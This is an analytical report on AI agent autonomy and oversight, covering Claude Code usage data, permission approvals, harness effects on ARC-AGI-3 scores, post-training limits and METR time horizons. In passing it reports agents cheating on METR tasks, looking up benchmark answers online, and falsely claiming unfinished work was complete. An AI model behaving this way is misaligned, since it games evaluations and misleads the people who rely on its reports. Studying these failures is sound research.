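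Users also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code at the time asked for approval before each action, but users could turn that off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each action beforehand, while experienced ones watch and step in when something goes wrong.

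Longer turns could produce the same pattern. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in any given minute, the chance over two minutes is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%. Experienced users whose turns were nearly twice as long would therefore interrupt about 9% of them, even if they watched no more closely.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for very simple goals, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude made the classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. But a customer's staff may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

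### From longer turns to an overhang

Anthropic argues that the longest turns rose smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if better models were the only cause. It infers that users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

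The smooth rise suggests that capability wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much autonomy was going unused. People take time to discover what a new model can do, so even a sudden improvement could produce a gradual rise. If the product improved, the model was also running in a better harness and might not have handled such long turns in the old one. The staff figures are more relevant because they include results, but new models came out during those months too, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

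Turn length is also a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and waiting makes a turn longer. *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code records by the engineering analytics company Jellyfish, put the median turn at one minute and the 99.9th percentile at 94 minutes. Its researchers looked at a few of the longest runs and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that was checking something every ten minutes and producing nothing.

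Jellyfish's trend was less smooth than Anthropic's. In spring 2026, the longest turns with the new Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes, then settled near 90, within the 70 to 100 minutes Jellyfish had recorded for Opus 4.6. A new model can therefore cause a jump, at least briefly.

Anthropic's figure also fell somewhat after mid-January. One possible reason is that the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February. If 1,000 turns in a million last more than 45 minutes and newcomers add another million short turns, the share of turns that long drops to one in 2,000 and the 99.9th percentile falls, even though nobody trusts Claude less. Anthropic also suggests that people had gone back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. Changes like these can also push the figure up.

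Anthropic also compares its figures with the time horizon of nearly five hours that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's 99.9th percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. But the five hours is how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. An agent that did five hours of human work in a 20-minute turn would be using all of that ability. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across the two measures, but it concludes in the main text that together they suggest models can handle more latitude than people give them. The horizon also assumes a 50% success rate, which is too low for most work that nobody will check.

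A direct test would randomly assign different permissions to similar users of the same model, then compare the finished work. Ordinary usage records can't replace this test because people choose how much autonomy to give an agent, and they probably give more when they expect it to succeed.

### Approval without checking

The overhang claim also assumes that human involvement holds models back, but often it may not. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after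 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default on its individual and team plans. The testers had no real projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than at work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar habit among 203 surveyed developers who use coding agents. Of the developers, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

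When a user approves every action, the session counts as supervised, but in practice the agent is choosing its own actions. Models are therefore already using some of the autonomy that looks unused. The 97% approval rate also doesn't show that Claude's proposals were nearly always right, because the testers approved many dangerous commands.

The survey provides some support for an overhang. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 activities, including testing, planning and security work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities only 2.1%. If developers matched autonomy to what models do well, the activity should matter more. Some developers are probably giving agents too little autonomy, though others may be giving them too much.

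Most of the variation remains unexplained. Part of it may come from finer distinctions between files or actions. In a survey that informed *Hedwig* (2026), a design for coding agents with adjustable autonomy, developers wanted strict oversight for some files or actions and much lighter oversight for others. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses described agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Tool developers can build much of that into the harness without changing the model.

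### Why Claude stops to ask

Claude also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask the user questions, which Anthropic trains it to do. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What was probably missing |
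|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference, or the judgement to choose |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Information about the goal |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

Missing information or access accounts for 46% of the stops. A better harness could prevent some of these, for example by giving the manager's agent a login for the promotions calendar. It couldn't do much about vague requests, because a skilled person would have to ask about those too. The largest group is the hardest to interpret. An agent that asks whether the manager cares more about profit margin or sales volume is using good judgement, but one that lists three causes of the fall and asks the manager to pick may be unable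 to tell which is right.

None of the common reasons for stopping is that the task was too difficult. That doesn't show much about ability, because a model can't stop for a difficulty it doesn't detect. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. In Anthropic's records, such a turn would count as one in which Claude stopped by itself. The developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Better access would prevent some of these mistakes, but probably not all.

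Independent records suggest that agents may ask for clarification too rarely. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted almost an hour, yet agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, since Claude could ask more often than users interrupt it and still ask rarely.

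Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected or rejected the agent's output or reported a failure. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the versions users saved to the project's history. These developers are early adopters, and language models did much of the labelling. Most sessions were labelled largely successful, so the agents were useful but needed a lot of correction.

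### Planning and execution

People hand over some decisions much more readily than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to Claude or the user. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

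Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's August figures. Users may reject a good plan because they have changed their minds, but they seem to disagree with Claude quite often when they look closely at what it intends to do. They may still be keeping some planning decisions that Claude could make well. Given how often they reject its plans, though, any unused capability is probably larger for carrying out a plan than for choosing one, and open-ended tasks depend heavily on which plan is chosen.

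The user's understanding of the task also matters. Claude rated how well each user in the June study seemed to understand the task. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions, and an expert's to about 12. The pattern remained after Anthropic controlled for the type of work and the model family. In comparisons between similar sessions, 15% of novices' sessions reached a success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

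This is good evidence that models can do more than many people get out of them. But the expert also helps a long run work by stating the goal precisely and knowing what to check. A manager who types "find out why our sales fell and fix it" contributes much less, and turning off approvals wouldn't make up for that.

### Unused capability or unseen limits

OpenAI and Microsoft make similar claims, though about a broader gap. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. It finds that, among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses "thinking capabilities" seven times as much as the median user. OpenAI bases this figure on reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working towards an answer. It acknowledges that this doesn't measure the most its tools could do. Heavy users of almost any product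 use it far more than typical users do, and someone with easy questions loses nothing when the model reasons briefly.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote about a "model overhang" in late 2025. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* describes this as ability that people will unlock only later, through better prompts, further training or finding the right uses. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also thinks that models are more capable than their current uses require. But in Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*, he calls autonomy "a little bit of a pipe dream" because people will always oversee these systems. Scott evidently doesn't see unused capability as a reason to let models work alone.

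All three companies sell AI and would benefit if people used it more. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* makes this criticism of OpenAI's report. Outsiders also can't fully check the companies' usage records.

Narayanan interprets the gap differently. In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, he suggests that people who deploy AI without much success may know something about its practical limits that the industry doesn't. Their most common concern is reliability, which his group found had lagged behind accuracy. The group measured whether an agent performs consistently, copes with small changes, can tell whether it succeeded, and fails in ways that people can recover from. Reliability on these measures had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

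Narayanan's point about consistency gives a sensible reason to withhold autonomy from a capable model. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 70% of a company's tasks and always fails on the rest. Once the company knows which tasks the agent can do, it can leave those to the agent. A second agent has a 30% chance of failing on any task, so its chance of getting ten in a row right is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. Both would score 70% on a benchmark. Checking everything the first agent does wastes some of its ability, but the second agent's work needs checking because any of its tasks could fail.

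Most of the evidence for an overhang comes from programming, which made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. No other field made up more than a few per cent. Anthropic expects that people may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. For example, a retailer that insists on approving every price change may be slow to adopt new technology, or it may have learned that it can't judge a discount until the end of the quarter.

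## How training and set-up limit what a model can do

Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the harness can show how the same model performs in different set-ups, which records of how people use agents can't. The cleanest such experiment used ARC-AGI-3, the set of games played without instructions, where scores rose so fast in 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games in one harness and 99.9% in another.

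### The same model in two harnesses

Each game takes place on a grid and has several levels. The agent has to discover what its moves do and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, scores each completed level by comparing the agent's number of moves $a$ with a human baseline $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

This score is capped, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 earns 1%. Astra's 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that it won 62.7% of the games, because an agent that finished every level with 26% more moves than the baseline would score about the same.

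ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, has a standard harness that gives every model the same bare interface. The model sees the game and carries forward the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, adds two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and it uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. Neither feature gives the model any information about the games.

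The two headline scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each setting, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
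| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same effort setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Extra reasoning seems to make up for some of the lost memory, since the model can work the game out again before each move, but it costs more. The best run in the standard harness cost about $26,000, compared with about $19,000 for the best run in the Provider Adapter.

The bottom row is puzzling because the adapter added 61 points even with reasoning switched off, when Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve. Compaction may explain most of that gain, but ARC Prize tested it together with the preservation of reasoning.

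Memory alone doesn't make a model good at these games, however. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones used for official scores. On the hidden games, Astra scored far above 38.3% even in the standard harness, where Sol scored 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the new model with the effect of the new harness.

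OpenAI's explanation also makes the gap harder to classify. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, and runs them that way in ChatGPT. The official harness that it examined in July discarded that reasoning after every move, and discarded the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. For a developer who can turn on two settings, the gap is only a design limit. But a model that had practised writing notes for itself might have lost much less, so part of the gap may also come from training. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Deciding what to write down takes a little judgement, which the manager's agent would also need if it had to resume the sales investigation the next morning.

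### From 13% to 98% with one model

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) ran Sol on the same public games inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where Sol could save files and write programs to analyse its observations. These runs and OpenAI's give six scores for the same model at max effort.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, without past reasoning | 13.3% | OpenAI |
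| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex in a simple loop | 89.6% | Rodionov |
| The same, with an instruction to stop and report when unsure | 91.0% | Rodionov |
| The same, with a script that restarts lost games | 93.3% | Rodionov |
| Codex with procedures written for these games | 97.9% | Rodionov |

The jump from the second row to the third doesn't come from a controlled comparison, because Rodionov also supplied images and used a different limit on moves. The comparison among the last four rows is much fairer.

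The restart script shows that a model can fail to use information it has been given. The written description already told the agent to restart after losing and to avoid restarting otherwise. Rodionov stopped the agent from restarting by itself and had a script apply the same rule, without adding any new facts about the games. Across two models and several effort settings, this change closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the general agent and the specialised one.

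Telling the agent to stop and report problems helped even though nobody answered the reports. When the agent reported a problem, an automatic program reminded it of the goal and told it to carry on. Scores still rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points on ARC-AGI-3, and in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line tasks, the changes were small, with some gains and some losses. Writing the report may have made the agent reconsider its approach, or the gains may have come only from extra computation, since the agent used more tokens in every comparison on the games and mazes. The results are consistent with both explanations. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the restart script almost tripled the cost while adding 11 points.

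Extra help doesn't always improve a model's performance. Before some of the mazes, Rodionov gave the agent seven practice mazes with open maps. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort settings. It raised Sol's scores at one setting and had mixed effects at the other.

Many developers expect stronger models to need less of this support. Rodionov's figures fit that idea if the gain is measured in points, but contradict it if the gain is measured as a share of the shortfall from 100%. The specialised procedures added 26 points for the weakest configuration, GPT-5.5 at high effort, and 8 for the strongest, which was already at 89.6% and had only about 10 points left to gain. They removed 35% of the weakest configuration's shortfall and 79% of the strongest's.

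### When people put the answer in the harness

A harness can also raise a score because its designer has already done the hard part. ARC Prize demonstrated this with a program that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public games. The organization also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness.

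The first result rules out the possibility that models scored low because they couldn't read the grids. The second shows that a harness may help very little once the game changes, which is why ARC Prize keeps scores from harnesses made for the benchmark off its official leaderboard.

The same caution applies to a widely repeated claim about Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA reported that its agent system, AVO, completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5 and scored 100%, and compared this with a model score of about 30%. The lower figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which tested the model at high effort for the official leaderboard, where public games don't count. The two results therefore differ in games, effort setting and harness, and NVIDIA warns that the gap doesn't measure what AVO contributed. AVO was carried over from an unrelated job, speeding up code for graphics chips, so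 its success is less likely to depend on tricks for these particular games. But NVIDIA did build a new interface for them, using ideas from an earlier ARC-AGI-3 harness.

Suppose an experienced analyst added a checklist to the harness of the manager's agent, telling it to look at the promotions calendar, compare regions and check the website for faults before considering the weather. The agent would probably do much better, so the shortfall would count as a design limit. But the analyst would have supplied the judgement about where to look, and the checklist might be useless if the next problem were a supplier going bankrupt.

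ARC Prize expects the best general ideas in harnesses to end up in models over time. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to write out its reasoning. The technique began outside the model, and OpenAI later built it into o1. A shortfall that first looks like a design problem can therefore look like a training problem later.

### Rankings that change with the harness

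*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) covers work closer to what companies want from agents. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. In the logs, some agents searched for the benchmark online instead of doing the task.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* used a larger set of results from this leaderboard, along with a second collection, to estimate which rankings would hold if conditions changed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, rankings of complete systems (a model with its harness) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the models themselves had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. A company can therefore learn quite reliably which product did best on a benchmark, but much less about which model is better.

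Testing on more tasks doesn't solve this. With unlimited tasks and $n$ harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking reaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is how much models differ in general and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is how much their differences depend on the harness. If the two are equal, two harnesses allow a reliability of at most 0.67, and four allow 0.80. All nine benchmarks on the leaderboard had only two or three. The paper estimates that even unlimited tasks would have added no more than about 0.10.

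*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 retail customer-service tasks in four harnesses. GPT-4o solved ten tasks in its best harness and six in its worst. It tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and finished last in another. With so few tasks, some of these differences could be due to chance.

Some harnesses improve results a lot by having the model try repeatedly. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of how coding agents work, notes that an agent that writes 40 mediocre fixes and picks the best may beat one that writes a single good fix. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 40 is right is $1 - 0.9^{40}$, or about 98.5%. A coding agent can find the right fix by running tests. The manager would have 40 explanations for the fall in sales and no test to choose between them,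 so this kind of harness helps least with the most open-ended tasks.

### AutoGPT and what came after it

AutoGPT is the best-known case of a harness that wasn't enough to make a model good at open-ended tasks. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released it in March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user typed a goal, and the program ran GPT-4 in a loop that let it split the goal into steps, search the web, run code, save notes and choose what to do next. Within weeks it became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users soon found that it repeated itself, strayed from the goal and ran up bills without finishing much.

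Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues tested AutoGPT, which runs GPT-4 in a loop, for *GAIA* (2023), a benchmark of questions that are simple for people but need browsing, files and several steps. AutoGPT answered 14.4% of the easiest questions, 0.4% of the middle group and none of the hardest. GPT-4 without the loop answered 9.1%, 2.6% and none. The loop helped a little on the easiest questions and, if anything, hurt on harder ones. GPT-4 did better than in either of these set-ups when a person chose its plugins for each question, answering 30.3% of the easiest group and 9.7% of the middle group.

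The loop has changed less than the models. Rodionov's simplest harness works much like AutoGPT's loop. It sends a goal, lets the model use files and code, and tells it to continue if it stops early. The script contains no strategy. With this harness, GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 27.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol at max effort scored 89.6%, so using a newer model that reasoned for longer raised the score by more than twice as much as any of Rodionov's harness changes. Developers had also begun to use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks with tools, which GPT-4 had not been trained to do when it ran in AutoGPT's loop.

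Tools and memory don't guarantee a high score. In May 2026, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the public games and gave it memory and code execution. It scored 5.2% at a cost of $2,912, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Two months later, three other harnesses had scored 99% or more, according to their builders. The leaderboard mostly omits which model each one used, so it doesn't show whether the harnesses or the models had improved.

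### Rewarding one reply at a time

When the reward in post-training comes from people's preferences, raters often compare two replies to the same message. A clarifying question does badly in this comparison. If a manager asks why sales fell, a page of plausible causes looks more helpful than "Do you care more about revenue or profit margin?" The question might lead to a much better answer two messages later, but the rater never sees that answer, so it doesn't raise the reward for asking.

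The same problem affects planning. A model that spends its first reply working out what it needs to know has not yet produced anything a rater can use.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) changed the reward in *CollabLLM*. For each reply the model might give, their method simulates how the conversation could continue, using another language model as the user. It then scores the whole conversation and credits the average score to the reply:

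$$R(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\,Q(h, m, f)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $m$ the reply, $f$ a simulated continuation and $Q$ the score, which rewards good results and good interaction and penalises long-winded conversations. Suppose an immediate answer would satisfy the manager in 40% of simulated conversations, for a score of 0.4. Asking a question first would raise that to 70%, but the extra exchange would subtract 0.1, for a score of 0.6, so the model now learns to ask. If the manager had already stated the goal, asking would only lower the score, and the model would learn to answer immediately.

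This approach was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with tasks in writing documents, coding and mathematics. It raised task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines, and a language model's ratings of the interaction by 46.3%. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

The baselines included the same model with a prompt asking it to be more collaborative. This helps separate the causes, because if the prompt had worked as well, the limit would have been one of design. Like the small model in an earlier section that learned to ask useful questions, this one improved without becoming larger. The main weakness is that the simulated user has a definite goal and can state it when asked. The manager may not have decided what "fix it" means until the agent asks, and may answer differently a week later.

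### Requests that arrive in pieces

People rarely give all the details at once, and models can do much worse as a result. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving a maths problem, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces than when the model received them in one message.

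In a control condition, models received all the pieces as a list in a single message and did nearly as well as with the original wording. Their performance therefore fell mainly because they received the pieces over several turns, not because the text was split up.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation repeatedly to see whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They called a model's 90th percentile score on a task its aptitude, and the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores its unreliability. If a model mostly scores near 90 in ten attempts at a task but sometimes drops to 30, its aptitude and unreliability are both high. When instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by roughly 15% while unreliability more than doubled, so the models could often still do the task but did it much less dependably.

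Judging from the conversations, this seems to have happened because models tended to propose a full solution before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then kept parts of that early attempt when the user supplied the missing facts. The manager's agent could likewise settle on the weather as the cause in its first reply, then treat a later remark about a cancelled promotion as a minor detail.

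These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and it is uncertain how much performance the newest ones lose. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also deteriorated. The ARC-AGI-3 results show that current models can learn over hundreds of moves if they keep their memory, but games don't test whether a model revises an assumption about what a user wants. Testing that would require giving a 2026 model the same split instructions.

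A harness can reduce the damage. Repeating the user's earlier messages recovered only part of the loss, perhaps because the model's own mistaken answers were still in its context. The control condition suggests that collecting everything the user has said and starting a new conversation would work better. This works well for a database query but is harder for an investigation, where the agent must also keep track of its own findings.

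### Fewer different answers

Post-training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared models trained only to imitate examples with models trained further on human preferences. The further training helped models handle unfamiliar inputs but made their outputs substantially less varied.

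Training on tasks with automatic checks can have a related effect. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted how many problems they solved at least once. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

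A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose the trained model solves six problems out of ten every time and never solves the other four. The base model has a 30% chance on each of nine problems and no chance on the tenth. The base model solves about three problems with one attempt at each and almost nine with 16 attempts, while the trained model solves six either way. Training has made success more dependable, but the model no longer solves some problems that the base model can solve with repeated attempts. Yue and colleagues tested fairly modest amounts of reinforcement learning on open models, so the result may not hold for the much heavier training behind current agents.

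For a coding task, this is usually a good tradeoff. The downside matters more when nobody knows where to look for the answer. If the manager runs the agent 20 times and it gives the weather as the cause every time, the agreement may only show that training has made that answer very likely. Asking another company's model may not help much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that different models often produced strikingly similar answers.

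Models still have some of this variety after training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people who compare answers prefer familiar-sounding text, which teaches models to favour typical replies. When they asked models to write several answers with a probability for each, variety in creative writing increased by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The manager could use the same method to get less obvious causes. But varied answers are easier to produce than to judge, and a longer list of causes helps only if somebody can investigate them.

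### Which limit each finding points to

The same shortfall can have more than one remedy, so the table puts each finding under the remedy with the best evidence so far.

| Finding | Likely limit | Why the label could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's lower score in the standard harness | Design | Practice at writing notes might also have closed the gap |
| Lost points when the agent controls its own restarts | Design | The script may have helped partly by prompting more computation |
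| AutoGPT's failures with GPT-4 | Trained-in or capability | Newer models differ in much more than their practice with tools |
| Answering when a question would help more | Trained-in | Simulated users may reward questions that real users find tiresome |
| Worse results when a request arrives in pieces | Design for simple requests, otherwise trained-in | Newer models may lose less |
| Answers that are too alike | Trained-in, with a partial fix by prompting | The extra answers may mostly be poor ones |
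| Opus 4.6 scoring zero on one game with and without a harness | Capability, provisionally | A different harness might have worked |

The last row is the closest thing here to a capability limit, but the result comes from one custom harness. Opus 5 later completed every public game in AVO, but both the model and the harness had changed by then. Finding out which change mattered would require running Opus 4.6 in AVO.

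## How well AI agents do open-ended work

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed way to win, so a high score doesn't show how an agent would handle the manager's request. Researchers have also given agents software tasks, freelance commissions, unpublished research questions and small shops to run. When an agent fails at one of these, it may have lacked information, carried out a sensible plan badly, or chosen the wrong thing to do.

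### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays skilled professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time $t$. One way to write the curve is

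$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. The author and investor Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, $k$ would be 1, and the curve would predict these success rates:

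| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 10 minutes | 99% |

A company that could tolerate only one failure in a hundred would therefore have to limit this model to tasks of about ten minutes. The last row extrapolates the curve well beyond what METR is willing to report. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could change the result.

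METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that the 50% and 80% time horizons both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure isn't a separate measurement. If a new model starts to solve some very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

### The figures for 2026

Models improved so quickly in 2026 that METR no longer had enough hard tasks to measure them reliably. In January, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In March, it corrected a mistake in its fitting method, which changed such figures somewhat. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May, it was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

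Cheating made the estimates even less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

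On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so "a working week" is largely a judgement of how long the tasks would take a person.

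### Code that passes its tests

METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and exactly specified, and a program scores them. The people it times have no background in the project, so they resemble new employees more than experienced ones. METR acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 40-hour horizon on software could have a 24-minute horizon, a hundredth as long, in some other field.

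METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of task, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar growth in time horizons but very different absolute lengths. A program could also score most of those tasks, so the results don't show how horizons grow on work that a program can't score.

Even within software, an agent's measured success depends on how its work is scored. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers read the code that passed and found that none of it could be added to the project without changes. It typically lacked adequate tests or documentation, and a person would have needed about 26 minutes on average to fix it.

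In a larger study from March 2026, METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 pieces of AI-written code without running the usual automatic grader. They would have rejected about half of the code that the grader passed. They also rejected about a third of the human-written code in the sample, all of which their projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this, their acceptance rate for the AI-written code was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score.

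Some of the rejected code didn't work or broke something else, which is poor execution. Other code worked but didn't meet the project's standards, and an agent may not know standards that nobody has written down. A human contributor would normally get comments and send a revised version, but METR didn't give the agents that chance. The study shows that test results overstate how much finished work agents produce, but one round of comments might have been enough to make much of the rejected code acceptable.

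### Work that only people can grade

METR's November tasks include a few that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

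Models are improving on the design task. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A model could get the higher rating without producing any useful designs if the bar is lower than what METR would need to run an evaluation itself.

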